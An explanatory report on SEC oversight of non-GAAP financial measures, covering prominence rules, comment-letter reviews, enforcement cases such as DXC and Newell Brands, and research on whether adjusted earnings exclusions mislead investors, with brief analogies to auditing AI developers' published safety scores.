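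A company that adjusts earnings for anything beyond the items in the definition of EBITDA must give the result a different title, such as "adjusted EBITDA". Free cash flow usually means cash from operations minus spending on property and equipment, but it has no uniform definition, so a company that reports it must describe the calculation. The company must also not imply that it can spend the whole amount, since it may have debts to repay.

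Real estate investment trusts, companies that own and rent out property, have a more settled measure called "funds from operations". Their trade association defines it, and the SEC staff accept the definition in force on May 17, 2016. A trust may publish its own variation if it follows the rules for non-GAAP measures. An industry can therefore agree on a common alternative to net income without making it part of GAAP, and investors can see where a company departs from it.

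### Which figure comes first

Question 102.10 explains what equal or greater prominence means. The software company could not head its earnings release "Record adjusted EBITDA of $45 million", because the headline omits the net loss of $40 million and calls the adjusted result a record without an equally prominent description of the GAAP result. Adding the loss at the end would not be enough, since the staff expect the GAAP figure to come first. They also object to larger or bolder type for the company's own figure, and to a chart of adjusted profit without a similar chart of GAAP profit.

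The prominence rule also covers the reconciliation. A table that starts with adjusted EBITDA and works back to the net loss gives too much weight to the company's figure, even though the arithmetic is the same. A full non-GAAP income statement also gives too much weight to the company's figures, and can look like an alternative set of accounts. The staff define it as a statement made up of non-GAAP measures that includes all or most of the lines and subtotals of the official one. A company that publishes a forecast without a full reconciliation must disclose the omission as prominently as the forecast.

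Many SEC staff comments on prominence are simple editing instructions. Deloitte's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Metrics* quotes one in which the staff told a company to discuss adjusted EBITDA after its net loss, and another in which they objected to free cash flow in a "Highlight" section without the closest GAAP measure. Instructions like these are much easier to apply than a rule that requires judging whether marketing is a normal cost.

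### Measures that disclosure cannot cure

Under Question 100.06, also new in 2022, a measure can be so misleading that even extensive, detailed disclosure about each adjustment would not cure it. Groupon's adjusted CSOI is probably the clearest example, since the staff rejected it despite a full reconciliation and several warnings.

This position partly conflicts with the case for reconciliation, which depends on readers being able to judge the adjustments for themselves. A professional analyst could have corrected Groupon's figure in seconds. Many other people would have seen or heard the $81.6 million figure only in a headline or a conversation, without the table. The staff's position protects those people, but it somewhat disadvantages readers who wanted to know how management viewed the business and could have made the correction.

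Companies often defend a disputed measure by saying that management uses it, as Groupon did, or that investors expect to see it. Ho reported that Sarah Lowe, a deputy chief accountant in the SEC division that reviews company filings, told an accounting conference on December 9, 2025 that such reasons generally do not, on their own, overcome the prohibitions. Internal use is also not a condition for publishing a measure, according to the 2010 answer.

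Lowe mentioned an exception for measures tied to important loan agreements. If a loan requires a company to keep its adjusted EBITDA above a certain level, investors may need that figure to judge whether the company is close to breaching the agreement, even if the figure excludes costs that Item 10(e) normally requires the company to include.

When SEC staff object to a measure or an adjustment, they generally expect the company to remove it from its next filing and all later public disclosures, including from earlier-period figures shown for comparison. A company that receives the objection only days before its results are due may get more time.

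### Vague standards and staff-made rules

At the same conference Heather Rosenberger, the division's chief accountant, conceded that companies "don't always understand" why the staff found a measure potentially misleading. Lowe advised them to telephone the reviewers. That may help the company concerned, but it does little for others trying to work out the limits in advance. The answers rely heavily on terms such as "normal", and the 2022 definition of "recurring" could include almost any operating expense that has occurred more than once. Question 100.06 gives no example of a measure that would mislead investors however fully it was explained.

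Critics also object that SEC staff make these decisions. The commissioners adopted Regulation G and Item 10(e) after publishing a proposal and inviting comments, but staff can revise their interpretations without that process, and the interpretations do not bind a court. In a commentary on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish articles, the author applied this objection to the order of figures, asking whether a company that put its own figure first would really be breaking the law. Item 10(e) requires "equal or greater" prominence, which on an ordinary reading allows two figures to appear side by side in either order, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not mention prominence.

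The critics have a good point about the order of figures. A strict GAAP-first requirement goes further than the rule's text, and the commissioners could have proposed one openly, although the SEC has enforced the prominence rule itself in a case that Parrino examined. The objection is weaker against the ban on misleading measures, because Congress ordered that ban and the commissioners adopted it. The staff still have to interpret the ban when they review a filing, and companies are probably better off with published interpretations than with none.

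In practice, a company may have little chance to test the staff's view in court. Groupon, for example, could not sell its shares until the SEC declared its registration effective, so a long argument over adjusted CSOI would have delayed the offering. Staff opinions therefore carry more force than their legal status suggests, which is a good reason to make them clear.

More precise rules would also have a drawback, because companies could satisfy them by changing labels. A company can already do this with the two-year test, the most exact limit on exclusions in Item 10(e), and leave its adjusted profit unchanged. A fixed list of forbidden exclusions would encourage the same response. Groupon could have split its marketing budget into new categories or renamed the expense, but neither step would have answered the staff's question about whether the business could run without spending the money.

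## How the SEC enforces the rules

The SEC enforces its non-GAAP rules mostly through comment letters. Staff in its Division of Corporation Finance, who also write the interpretations of these rules, read companies' filings and send letters questioning disclosures that look doubtful. A separate Division of Enforcement can bring a formal case that ends in a public order and a penalty, but it rarely does so over a non-GAAP measure. *SEC Sanctions ADT Over Non-GAAP Financial Measures in Earnings Releases* (Silverman, Grabar and colleagues, 2019) cites a count of 382 comment letters on non-GAAP disclosures in the first nine months of 2018. In the two and a half years to the end of 2018, the SEC brought formal cases over such disclosures against two companies and two former executives of a third.

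### A review from start to finish

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the SEC to review each public company's filings at least once every three years. *SEC Comment Letters on Firms' Use of Non-GAAP Measures* (Jo and Yang, 2020) describes how a review works. A company usually announces its quarterly results in an earnings release and files the full report later. The SEC staff may examine both. If they have questions, they send the company a letter with a list of comments, most of which may have nothing to do with non-GAAP measures. A July 2011 letter to Core Laboratories contained 14 comments on other matters in the company's annual report and one on a non-GAAP figure in its earnings release.

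The company answers in writing. It can defend its figure, supply more information or promise to change later filings. The staff may ask further questions, and the exchange continues until the staff write that they have no more comments. The SEC publishes both sides of the correspondence on EDGAR, its online database of filings, at least 20 days after that. Before 2012 the wait was at least 45 days.

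Until the SEC publishes the letters, outsiders cannot learn about the review, so investors may rely on an adjusted profit figure while the staff are questioning it. Even after publication, the letters are hard to follow because EDGAR lists each one by roughly the date it was written instead of grouping the exchange. A reader has to pick the letters out of a long list of other filings.

Companies sometimes keep a measure that the SEC staff has challenged. Audit Analytics, a research firm that maintains a database of comment letters, describes a 2018 exchange between the staff and the retailer Nordstrom. Nordstrom had published a measure that replaced the rent on its leased properties with estimated depreciation, as if it owned them. The staff suspected individually tailored accounting and told Nordstrom to remove the adjustments or justify them. Nordstrom defended them and promised a clarifying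 disclosure in later filings, and the staff closed the review.

In December 2016, SEC staff questioned Hanesbrands, a clothing company, about excluding acquisition and integration costs from its non-GAAP measures three years in a row. Hanesbrands replied that the costs came from several separate transactions and would not continue. The staff accepted this after another round of letters. The argument might be harder to make today because the staff broadened its definition of a recurring expense in 2022.

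### The 2016 campaign and the counts since

When the staff published their stricter answers in May 2016, the division's chief accountant, Mark Kronforst, said the next quarter would be "a great opportunity for companies to self-correct". Ciesielski (2016) worked with Audit Analytics to analyse the comment letters that followed. From July 1 to October 31, the SEC sent 1,426 letters to 479 companies, of which 207 (43%) received at least one comment on a non-GAAP measure.

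The SEC's most common objection was that companies gave non-GAAP measures undue prominence, followed by adjustments shown net of tax. The third was the exclusion of normal operating expenses, raised with 9.7% of the companies that received non-GAAP comments, and the fourth was tailored accounting. Ciesielski was surprised that companies had trouble with such simple rules. But most of the letters concerned filings from before the new answers came out, so they mainly reflect what companies did under the older, looser guidance.

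Companies quickly reordered their figures after the guidance. Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement Action for Violation of Non-GAAP Equal or Greater Prominence Requirement* cites Audit Analytics data showing that 81% of S&P 500 companies then gave GAAP figures the most prominent place in their earnings releases, up from 52% a quarter earlier. Comments about prominence later became less common. In the second half of 2016, 145 companies received one, or 37.6% of those that received any non-GAAP comment. In the first half of 2018, 27 did, or 22.1%.

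Over the same period, the share of non-GAAP comments about tailored accounting rose from 6.5% to 12.3%, which Audit Analytics reads as a shift towards harder questions. But the number of companies that received such comments probably fell, from roughly 25 to 15. This estimate is based on the percentages for prominence, which imply that about 386 companies received non-GAAP comments in the earlier period and about 122 in the later one.

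More recent figures are for whole exchanges, each of which may include several letters. *Corp Fin Comment Trends* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the SEC started 1,485 exchanges about companies' regular reports in 2016 but only 545 in 2021. The number recovered to 1,074 in 2023, then fell to 975 in 2024 and 423 in 2025. Non-GAAP measures were the most common topic for most of the decade. In 2025 they ranked third, at 26% of exchanges, behind the discussion of results (33%) and business segment reporting (28%).

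The 2025 total is incomplete because it includes only letters that the SEC had published by March 6, 2026. PLI's *SEC Comment Letter Posting News* (2026) reports that the staff told a conference they were about five months behind in posting letters. Some of the fall is probably real, since EY also found fewer letters in the year to June 2025. EY still ranked non-GAAP measures in the top two topics. In a later post, *PwC Report Highlights Staff Comment Trends* (2026), Jenkins notes that non-GAAP measures were also among the ten most common topics in the year to March 2026.

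### What changes after a letter

Jo and Yang studied which companies receive non-GAAP comments and what they do next. They first collected 5,958 annual and quarterly reports that the SEC had reviewed between 2004 and July 2016 and that contained the phrase "non-GAAP". SEC letters with non-GAAP comments covered 1,615 of these reports (27%). The sample is somewhat rough because a letter may cover several filings and the database does not show which of them prompted the comment.

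They therefore built a smaller sample by hand, with 604 earnings releases whose adjusted profit figures had definitely drawn an SEC comment and 674 releases for comparison. The comparison companies were similar in size and usually in the same industry, and the SEC had reviewed their reports for the same period without commenting on their releases.

The strongest predictor of a comment was a full non-GAAP income statement, which looks like an alternative set of accounts. Half of the releases that drew comments contained one, compared with 13.4% of the others. Including one raised the probability of a comment by about 51 percentage points, other things equal. A GAAP loss raised it by about 11 points and a prominently placed adjusted profit by about 8, but neither effect was statistically significant once Jo and Yang controlled for the non-GAAP income statement.

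Companies with larger exclusions were not more likely to receive comments. The gap between adjusted and GAAP earnings per share averaged 0.9% of the share price at companies that received a comment and 1.6% at those that did not. The staff were also not significantly more likely to write to a company that had turned a GAAP loss into an adjusted profit. They did not necessarily overlook the worst cases, since a large exclusion may be a genuine one-off write-down, while a small one may remove an ordinary cost every year. Still, the SEC's chief accountant at the time had named the extent of exclusions as one of the agency's main concerns, and the choice of recipients does not reflect that concern.

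To measure the effect of a letter, Jo and Yang compared the change in recipients' next filings with the change at reviewed companies that had received no non-GAAP comment. A comment raised the probability that a company dropped its non-GAAP measures altogether by 2.2 percentage points in annual and quarterly reports and by 1.8 points in earnings releases. These effects are small in absolute terms, but only 8% of the companies in the earnings-release sample dropped their measures at all. For the reports, Jo and Yang counted a measure as dropped when the phrase "non-GAAP" disappeared, so a company that kept reporting adjusted EBITDA without using the phrase would count as having dropped it.

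Companies that kept their measures changed how they presented them. Relative to the comparison group, recipients became about 37 percentage points less likely to publish a full non-GAAP income statement and 13 percentage points less likely to highlight adjusted profit at the top of the release. They also used the phrase "non-GAAP" more often, which Jo and Yang interpret as fuller explanation, but it could equally be added boilerplate.

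The amounts they excluded did not change significantly, even when the staff had specifically questioned the exclusions. The hypothetical software company from earlier, which had a loss of $40 million and adjusted EBITDA of $45 million, would typically respond to a letter by moving the loss to the top of its release without changing its adjusted EBITDA.

There are several possible reasons. Managers may resist changing the calculation because investors follow the adjusted figure, and Jo and Yang found that exchanges about exclusions were particularly hard to resolve. The staff may also have accepted the company's explanation, as they did with Hanesbrands, in which case the company had no reason to reduce the exclusion. And a company could have replaced a doubtful exclusion with a better one of similar size, which would not show up in a study of total amounts.

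Jo and Yang did not check whether the two groups were already diverging before the letters arrived. That matters less for the income statements, since the staff had directly asked many companies to remove them. A more serious limit is that the sample ends in July 2016, so the staff wrote nearly all of these letters before the campaign and before publishing their answer on normal operating expenses. Later letters may have had more effect on the amounts.

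### When the remedy removes useful information

The staff also objected to the full non-GAAP income statement more often than to anything else. Jo and Yang classified 573 letters about earnings releases and found that 312 objected to this format, compared with 188 that questioned what the company had left out. *Securities and Exchange Commission Regulation and Non-GAAP Income Statements* (Gomez, Heflin and Wang, 2023) found that removing the format worsened the information investors had, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the format had misled them.

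The study compared companies that dropped the format on the SEC's instructions with other companies, before and after the change. After companies dropped the format, analysts' profit forecasts became less accurate and disagreed more with one another. Earnings announcements, including the adjusted profit figures in them, became less informative. Information asymmetry, the gap between what better-informed and less-informed investors know, increased. Companies that had received no letter were also more likely to drop the format after the SEC had written to another company in their industry.

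A full adjusted income statement can show detail that a short reconciliation leaves out. The software company's reconciliation has a single line for $35 million of stock pay. A full statement might show that $20 million went to engineers, $10 million to sales staff and $5 million to administrators. An analyst who forecasts research spending separately from sales costs needs that breakdown. Gomez and colleagues found that companies tended to publish these statements when their business and disclosures were complex and when they had many analysts and institutional shareholders. This suggests that the companies were at least partly responding to demand from professional readers.

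The staff was thinking of other readers, who might mistake the company's statement for the official one. The study shows that the policy had a drawback, less accurate analyst forecasts, but it does not prove that the policy was wrong overall, because fewer of these other readers may have been misled. A company willing to do the extra work could keep most of the detail by listing each adjustment by department in its reconciliation.

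### When the SEC brings a case

The SEC has brought few formal cases over non-GAAP measures since 2003. In 2009 it charged SafeNet, a data-security company, with raising its adjusted earnings by classifying ordinary operating expenses as one-off integration costs. In September 2016 it sued two former accounting executives of American Realty Capital Properties, a real estate investment trust, for inflating the trust's performance. In each of the four company cases below, the company settled without admitting or denying the findings.

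| Company and year | Measure | Main finding on the measure | Company's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDC Partners, 2017 | Organic revenue growth, EBITDA | Undisclosed adjustment; GAAP figures less prominent | $1.5 million, also covering undisclosed benefits for its chief executive |
| ADT, 2018 | Adjusted EBITDA | GAAP figures missing from headlines | $100,000 |
| DXC Technology, 2023 | Non-GAAP net income | Unrelated costs in an excluded category | $8 million |
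| Newell Brands, 2023 | Core sales growth | Sales moved into earlier quarters without adequate disclosure | $12.5 million |

CFO (2017), a publication for finance executives, counted the case against MDC Partners, an advertising group, as only the third of its kind. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of MDC Partners Inc* (2017), the case began with an ordinary comment letter in November 2012, in which SEC staff said the company's latest earnings release might breach the prominence rule. In December, MDC promised to comply in future. Its next release, in February 2013, broke the rule, and so did every quarterly release until April 2014.

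MDC had also changed how it calculated organic revenue growth, which it described as growth excluding acquisitions and currency movements. In 2012 two of its subsidiaries switched from reporting gross revenue to net revenue, which lowered their reported sales. MDC recalculated the previous year's figures on the new basis before calculating growth. Suppose last year's revenue was $200 million under the old method or $180 million under the new one, and this year's is $189 million under the new method. Revenue has grown by 5% with the recalculation but fallen by 5.5% without it.

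This adjustment was arguably the right way to compare the two years. MDC's mistake was to leave it out of the published definition and provide no table reconciling the growth figure to GAAP revenue. Readers who relied on that definition would have expected a lower number. It is hard to tell from the penalty how seriously the SEC took this, because the same order covered MDC's failure to disclose $11.3 million in benefits for its chief executive, including cosmetic surgery and yacht expenses.

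ADT, a security company, committed no such additional misconduct. The headline of its 2017 earnings release announced an 8% rise in adjusted EBITDA and did not mention net income or loss. The headline of its next release, for the first quarter of 2018, announced a 7% rise in adjusted EBITDA. That release also listed adjusted net income of $249 million, up 26%, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *SEC Fines ADT Inc. $100k for Non-GAAP Disclosure in Earnings Releases* (2019). The GAAP net loss, which had grown from $141 million to $157 million, appeared only in the body of the release.

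Silverman and colleagues point out that the ADT case was the first non-GAAP case in which the SEC did not also find a material misstatement or omission. ADT's non-GAAP figures were accurate, and its releases included the GAAP figures. The penalty was tiny for a company of its size, so any deterrent effect must have come mainly from the publicity and from the warning that the SEC could enforce the prominence rule on its own.

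### What separates a letter from a case

The SEC often gives companies a chance to correct a disclosure before it considers a penalty. Around the time of the MDC case, Audit Analytics' *Could the MDC Partners Enforcement Action Have Been Predicted* counted at least 78 companies that had received letters citing the staff's answer on prominence. Unlike a company that simply gets the order of its figures wrong, MDC had promised to fix the problem and then repeated it for six quarters, and the SEC found that DXC and Newell had misled investors about their results over several periods.

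In the first half of 2018, the SEC sent 27 companies letters about the prominence of non-GAAP measures, but it penalized ADT for releases published in the same six months. Silverman and colleagues suggest that the SEC may have chosen a formal case because the breach was easy to establish. That is plausible, since anyone can check whether a headline contains a GAAP figure. But many of the companies that received letters had presumably made equally obvious mistakes, so the choice between a letter and a case depends partly on the SEC's discretion.

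The two divisions also work from different evidence. Staff reviewing a filing see what the company has published and its replies to their comments. Investigators can obtain internal emails, spreadsheets and testimony. This difference matters little for a misplaced headline, but a great deal when the presentation looks correct and the problem is in the underlying numbers.

Newell, a maker of consumer products, used "core sales growth" to explain its underlying sales trend. The SEC (2023) found that in 2016 and 2017 Newell had pulled sales forward into earlier quarters without adequate disclosure. Suppose a company sold $100 million in every quarter last year and demand has not changed. If it persuades shops to take $5 million of next quarter's orders early, it can report 5% growth. The next quarter then starts $5 million short, so the company must bring forward $10 million to report 5% again.

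Like the lease gain at Trump Hotels, early sales would not show up in a reconciliation, because they count in both GAAP revenue and the company's measure. Investigators could compare the published results with what managers had written internally. Newell announced "strong" or "solid" results for quarters that it privately called disappointing. The SEC also found accounting that did not comply with GAAP, including changes made after the chief executive, Michael Polk, told staff to "scrub" the company's accruals (its estimates of costs not yet paid). Polk paid a $110,000 penalty.

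### DXC and the missing controls

The SEC's *In the Matter of DXC Technology Company* (2023) describes in detail how DXC came to include unrelated expenses in the merger costs it excluded from its adjusted profit.

DXC told investors that the category covered integration planning, financing and advisory fees for its mergers, along with the costs of separating one of its businesses. Individual business units proposed expenses for it, and a financial planning group approved them. Units had a reason to propose as much as they could, because every approved expense was removed from their internal profit and loss accounts. The planning group did not require units to document why an expense qualified and did not consistently record its own reasons for approval. Nobody systematically rechecked approvals from year to year.

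At the end of each quarter, the planning group sent a spreadsheet with tens of thousands of lines to the controller's department, which was responsible for the published figures. Some planners believed the controller's department would decide which costs belonged in the category. The department's reviewers believed the planners had checked the costs more thoroughly than they had. Neither group compared the costs with the description DXC gave investors.

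Over six quarters, the category included more than $38 million for moving a data centre. Before the merger that created DXC, the landlord had refused to renew the lease, so the company would have had to move anyway. The move also combined two facilities after the merger, which made it look like an integration cost. Other items included the cost of complying with a new lease accounting standard and part of a legal settlement with a dismissed executive.

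An assistant controller repeatedly questioned tens of millions of dollars of these costs and wrote in one email of raising the matter "every quarter". In two quarters, DXC published its results without the supporting information that the controller's department had asked for. In three quarters, it overstated its adjusted net income by at least $29 million, $30 million and $24 million, or a little over 5% each time.

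The SEC found that DXC had been negligent, which is enough under the two anti-fraud provisions it used, but did not claim that the company had intended to deceive anyone. It also found a breach of Regulation G's ban on misleading measures, and relied on a separate rule that requires companies to maintain disclosure controls, the procedures that ensure the right information reaches their public reports. DXC had circulated drafts of a non-GAAP policy after the merger but never adopted one, which left many employees to classify costs by their own judgment.

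The settlement required DXC to introduce such a policy within 120 days. Staff who knew the SEC's rules would have to approve each type of adjustment and record why it qualified, and a committee would periodically check that the company's practice matched its public description. When it announced the case, the SEC (2023) stressed that companies that choose to publish their own measures must describe them accurately.

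The SEC tested DXC's calculation against DXC's own definition, so that standard does not depend on GAAP. A regulator could apply the same test to an AI developer that publishes a rate of harmful answers and defines what counts as harmful. The regulator would need the test records and scoring decisions, as the SEC needed DXC's spreadsheets and emails to see what the company had put in the category.

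## How common company-defined measures are, and whether they mislead

Almost every large American company publishes some non-GAAP measure. Audit Analytics' *Long-Term Trends in Non-GAAP Disclosures* found that 97% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large listed companies, did so in 2017. Fewer companies report adjusted profit. *2025 Non-GAAP Adjustments Report Is Here* (2025), from the data firm Calcbench and Suffolk University, found that 351 companies, or 71% of the index, reported adjusted net income or adjusted earnings per share (EPS) for fiscal 2024.

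The first count is higher mainly because it includes measures such as EBITDA and free cash flow. A company that adjusts only its cash flow appears in the first count but not the second. Radical Compliance's *Non-GAAP Reporting, Popular as Ever* used the Audit Analytics data to count companies that report any adjusted income figure, a definition between the other two, and got 82%.

Smaller companies publish adjusted profits much less often than larger ones. *A Decade Later*, a working paper by Ashby, Christensen and colleagues (2026), examined adjusted earnings per share at about 5,000 US companies between 2013 and 2023. Overall, about 43% of companies published such a figure in recent quarters.

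| Companies | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, 2017 | Any non-GAAP measure | 97% |
| S&P 500, 2017 | Any adjusted income figure | 82% |
| S&P 500, fiscal 2024 | Adjusted net income or EPS | 71% |
| Broad US sample, recent quarters | Adjusted EPS | about 43% |
| Larger half of that sample, 2023 | Adjusted EPS | 58% |
| Smaller half of that sample, 2023 | Adjusted EPS | 20% |

Non-GAAP measures have become more common. Gies College of Business (2018) reported Audit Analytics' figures for about 300 companies that were public in both 1996 and 2016. The share with a non-GAAP measure rose from 59% in 1996 to 76% in 2006 and 97% in 2017. The average number of non-GAAP measures per filing also rose, from 2.35 in 1996 to 7.45 in 2016, according to Deloitte's *Prevalence of Non-GAAP Information*.

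Adjusted EPS stopped spreading around the time of the SEC's 2016 campaign. Ashby and colleagues found that the share of companies publishing it rose from under 30% in 2003 to about half in 2015, fell in 2016 and never fully recovered. But large companies kept using non-GAAP measures. Audit Analytics' *A Look at Non-GAAP Reporting after New SEC Guidance* found at least one such measure at 88% of S&P 500 companies in the third quarter of 2015 and at 96% in the fourth quarter of 2016, after the SEC staff had published stricter guidance.

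### How far the adjusted figures depart from GAAP

Of the 351 companies in Calcbench's count, 89% reported adjusted earnings above their GAAP earnings. Adjustments across all 351 came to $304 billion, or about $870 million per company, and made average adjusted net income roughly 30% higher than average GAAP net income.

A few very large items have a big effect on that average. Intel had a GAAP loss of $19.2 billion for 2024 but an adjusted loss of $600 million (Serwer 2025, *What's Behind The 'Stupid' Earnings Flood*, Barron's). The difference of $18.6 billion is about 6% of the total for all 351 companies. Large write-downs also explain much of the change from year to year. Calcbench's *Study finds a widening gap between non-GAAP and GAAP reporting* (2023) found a difference of 38% for 2022, up from 14% for 2021, in a random sample of 200 S&P 500 companies. The figure fell to 29% for 2023.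 In Financial Planning's *S&P 500 companies boost profit by stripping more items from earnings*, Calcbench's chief executive, Pranav Ghai, attributed the fall to the lack of write-downs like those of 2022, when two companies wrote down $41 billion between them, nearly a fifth of that year's total.

*The Disclosure of Non-GAAP Earnings Information in the Presence of Transitory Gains* (Curtis, McVay and Whipple, 2014) points out that GAAP makes companies record some losses before they are certain but does not let them do the same with gains. One-off items are therefore mostly losses, and a company that honestly removed all of them would usually report a higher profit. For this reason, the 89% should not be read as the share of companies that flatter their results.

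Whether an exclusion misleads depends on whether the cost recurs. In 2023 the manufacturer 3M excluded $11.6 billion of litigation expense, saying it was not a normal operating cost. Oracle, the software company, had recorded a restructuring charge in each of the five years before Serwer wrote, and Ghai told him that this "doesn't sit well with me". Few readers would check five years of tables for every company they follow, but researchers use a statistical test to do something similar for thousands of companies at once.

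### The persistence test

Companies usually justify an exclusion by calling the cost a one-off, or by pointing out that it used no cash. Both claims have consequences that anyone can check later. A cost that was a one-off should tell us nothing about next year's profit, and a cost that never uses cash should tell us nothing about next year's cash flow. The usual test is a regression, which Ashby and colleagues set up as follows:

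Performance over the next four quarters = β₀ + β₁ × non-GAAP earnings + β₂ × exclusions + controls + error

Exclusions here are GAAP earnings minus non-GAAP earnings. If a company earns $8 million in a quarter under GAAP and $10 million by its own measure, because it left out a $2 million cost, its exclusions are −$2 million. The controls account for differences in factors such as size, sales growth and earnings volatility.

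The coefficient β₁ is the change in next year's performance that goes with one more dollar of non-GAAP earnings this quarter. If profits repeated exactly every quarter, β₁ would be 4. The coefficient β₂ is the corresponding change for one more dollar of exclusions. If β₂ is zero, the company was right to treat the excluded cost as irrelevant to the future. If β₂ is as large as β₁, the excluded cost is as lasting as the non-GAAP earnings.

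| Coefficient | 2003–2012 | 2013–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-GAAP earnings, predicting operating earnings | 2.721 | 2.838 |
| Exclusions, predicting operating earnings | 0.242 | 0.638 |
| Non-GAAP earnings, predicting operating cash flow | 2.643 | 2.556 |
| Exclusions, predicting operating cash flow | 0.098 | 0.272 |

For the company with the $2 million exclusion, the later figures imply operating earnings about $1.3 million lower over the following year (2 × 0.638), and the earlier figures imply about $0.5 million lower. If the cost were as persistent as the company's own profit figure, the reduction would be about $5.7 million.

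Non-GAAP earnings are still 4.4 times as persistent as exclusions when the test predicts earnings, and 9.4 times when it predicts cash flow. A reader who had to forecast from one number would do well to use the adjusted one. But the same ratios were about 11 and 27 in 2003–2012, so ignoring the exclusions now hurts a forecast more than it did then.

The earnings test can miss charges that recur every year. Its measure of future operating earnings comes from Compustat, a database of company accounts, and leaves out what Compustat classifies as "special items", such as restructuring charges. If a company restructures every year and Compustat classifies the charge as special each time, the measure never includes the later charges, and the first exclusion looks like a one-off. Oracle's habit could therefore pass the earnings test. The cash-flow version would detect the pattern only to the extent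 that the company paid the costs in cash.

The test also requires later accounts that follow the same official rules as the earlier ones. If an AI developer excluded a bad result from its safety score as unrepresentative, outsiders could check that claim this way only if someone kept measuring the same thing afterwards.

### What companies leave out now

The rise in persistence fits a change in what companies exclude. Ashby and colleagues call special items non-recurring and all other exclusions recurring. The share of managers' adjusted EPS figures that left out recurring items rose from 68% in 2003 to 89% in 2023, and the share that left out non-recurring items rose from 56% to 72%.

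The median exclusion also doubled, from 11 cents a share in 2013 to 22 cents in 2023, and the recurring part rose from 6 cents to 13. (The paper's text gives "0.11 cents" and "0.22 cents", but its tables give these amounts in dollars.) Part of the increase probably reflects generally higher earnings per share, but average GAAP EPS was only about 40% higher in 2013–2023 than in the decade before, which seems too little to explain a doubling.

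To see which costs companies excluded, the researchers read the announcements of 50 randomly chosen companies for the fourth quarter of every odd-numbered year. In the later period, 38.5% left out the amortization of intangible assets, 34.6% restructuring and 34.3% stock pay. The same share, 38.5%, had at least one exclusion too unusual to fit a common category, which makes companies harder to compare. Before 2013, the largest exclusions included lawsuit settlements and losses on repaying debt early. Stock pay and amortization have since replaced them near the top, behind write-downs of goodwill, which is the premium a company pays for a business over the value of its identifiable assets.

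The exclusion of stock pay could account for the high coefficient for future earnings, but it does not explain why the coefficient for cash flow also rose, from 0.098 to 0.272. A defender of these measures could reasonably argue that the earnings result is not evidence of deception, because the expense was always going to appear in next year's accounts. On this view, companies exclude stock pay because it uses no cash, without claiming it is a one-off, and they disclose the amount in the reconciliation.

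Persistence also moved with the SEC's attention. In Ashby and colleagues' year-by-year regressions, the coefficients peaked in 2015 and 2016, dropped noticeably after the comment-letter campaign, and then returned to about their 2016 level. The timing suggests that the campaign worked for a while but doesn't prove it, because the staff's stricter answers applied to every company at once, leaving no comparison group. Jo and Yang's study of earlier letters, which did have a comparison group, found no significant change in the amounts recipients excluded.

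### Whether analysts keep managers honest

Securities analysts also publish adjusted earnings, and they need not exclude every item that managers exclude. The I/B/E/S database collects analysts' forecasts and the actual results calculated on the same basis, so researchers can see where analysts and managers differ.

By this measure, managers have become more restrained. Among cases in which managers or analysts published adjusted EPS, the share in which only managers did fell from 13.6% in 2003–2012 to 5.4% in 2013–2023. When both published a figure, the manager's was higher only about 1.6% of the time. Having fewer exclusions made only by managers is an improvement, because these are still the most persistent kind.

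Closer agreement could also mean that analysts have relaxed their standards, and the coefficients give this some support. In the earlier decade, exclusions had a coefficient of about 0.52 for future earnings where only managers published a non-GAAP figure, and 0.19 where both managers and analysts did. In the later decade, the coefficient where both published was 0.545, so analysts now accept exclusions about as persistent as those managers used to make alone.

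The results for cash flow are milder. Where both managers and analysts published a figure, the later coefficient was only 0.087, as one would expect if most of what they agree to exclude is stock pay and amortization. The cash-flow coefficients were much higher where only one of them published, including quarters when only analysts did. Those analyst-only quarters make up about a fifth of the sample behind the main results, so some of the apparent decline in quality is not due to managers.

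### Whether investors were misled

A persistent exclusion does no harm if investors allow for it. *The Predictive Value of Expenses Excluded from Pro Forma Earnings* (Doyle, Lundholm and Soliman, 2003) reports that Bradshaw and Sloan (2002) found share prices moved more closely with adjusted earnings than with GAAP earnings. This could be because the adjusted figures were better or because they misled investors, and we cannot tell which from share prices on the day of an announcement.

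Doyle and his co-authors therefore looked at what happened over the following three years. Their example of the practice was AT&T, whose release for the fourth quarter of 2001 reported a headline profit of 5 cents a share, one cent better than analysts had forecast. Under GAAP, the company had lost 39 cents a share. The release briefly described the excluded expenses on its fifth page and gave the GAAP income statement on page 17. Of the 44 cents excluded, 18 were special items, mainly severance pay. The other 26 included losses on investments and on selling businesses, and a large component described only as "other".

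In their sample, each dollar of adjusted quarterly earnings predicted $7.90 of operating cash flow over three years, and each dollar of excluded expenses predicted $3.33 less. Special items explained little of that reduction. Each dollar of other excluded expenses predicted $6.42 less cash, so those expenses were nearly as persistent as the adjusted earnings that left them out.

Investors did not fully allow for this, although share prices reacted somewhat less favorably to announcements with large exclusions. Doyle and colleagues calculated the return from buying the tenth of companies with the lowest "other" exclusions and betting against the tenth with the highest. The three-year return averaged 29.9% and was positive for portfolios formed in 10 of the 11 years.

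This is probably the best evidence that non-GAAP figures have misled the market as a whole. However, companies with large exclusions may have differed in some way that the study's controls for risk missed. The data also come from before Regulation G, when a company could announce an adjusted profit without reconciling it to GAAP. Curtis and colleagues cite later research that found less mispricing once the rule was in force.

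The accounting analyst Ciesielski told Serwer that many investors want to be misled and will buy anything with better numbers than last year. If he is right, a fuller table will do little to help these investors, but their buying still affects the price everyone else pays.

### What changed after Regulation G

Several studies compared company behaviour before and after the SEC intervened. Kolev, Marquardt and McVay (2008) examined nearly 105,000 quarterly results from 1998 to 2004 in *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting*. Before the intervention, each dollar of exclusions was associated with 55 cents of expenses over the next four quarters, compared with 24 cents afterwards. Exclusions still contained recurring costs, but less than half as much as before.

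Kolev and colleagues identified 28 companies that had published adjusted earnings before the intervention and then stopped. Their earlier exclusions had been significantly worse than other companies'. The sample is small, but it is some evidence against the worry that disclosure rules drive out honest companies that find them a nuisance.

Heflin and Hsu's 2008 study also found an improvement. *Has the Regulation of Non-GAAP Disclosures Influenced Managers' Use of Aggressive Earnings*, by Black, Christensen and colleagues, reports that the 2008 study found exclusions became rarer and smaller, and adjusted earnings became modestly less likely to meet or beat analysts' forecasts. Black and his co-authors found much the same over a longer period, using hand-collected press releases. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers were less likely to exclude recurring costs that analysts kept in, though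 some companies became more aggressive about particular items, including interest, tax and stock pay.

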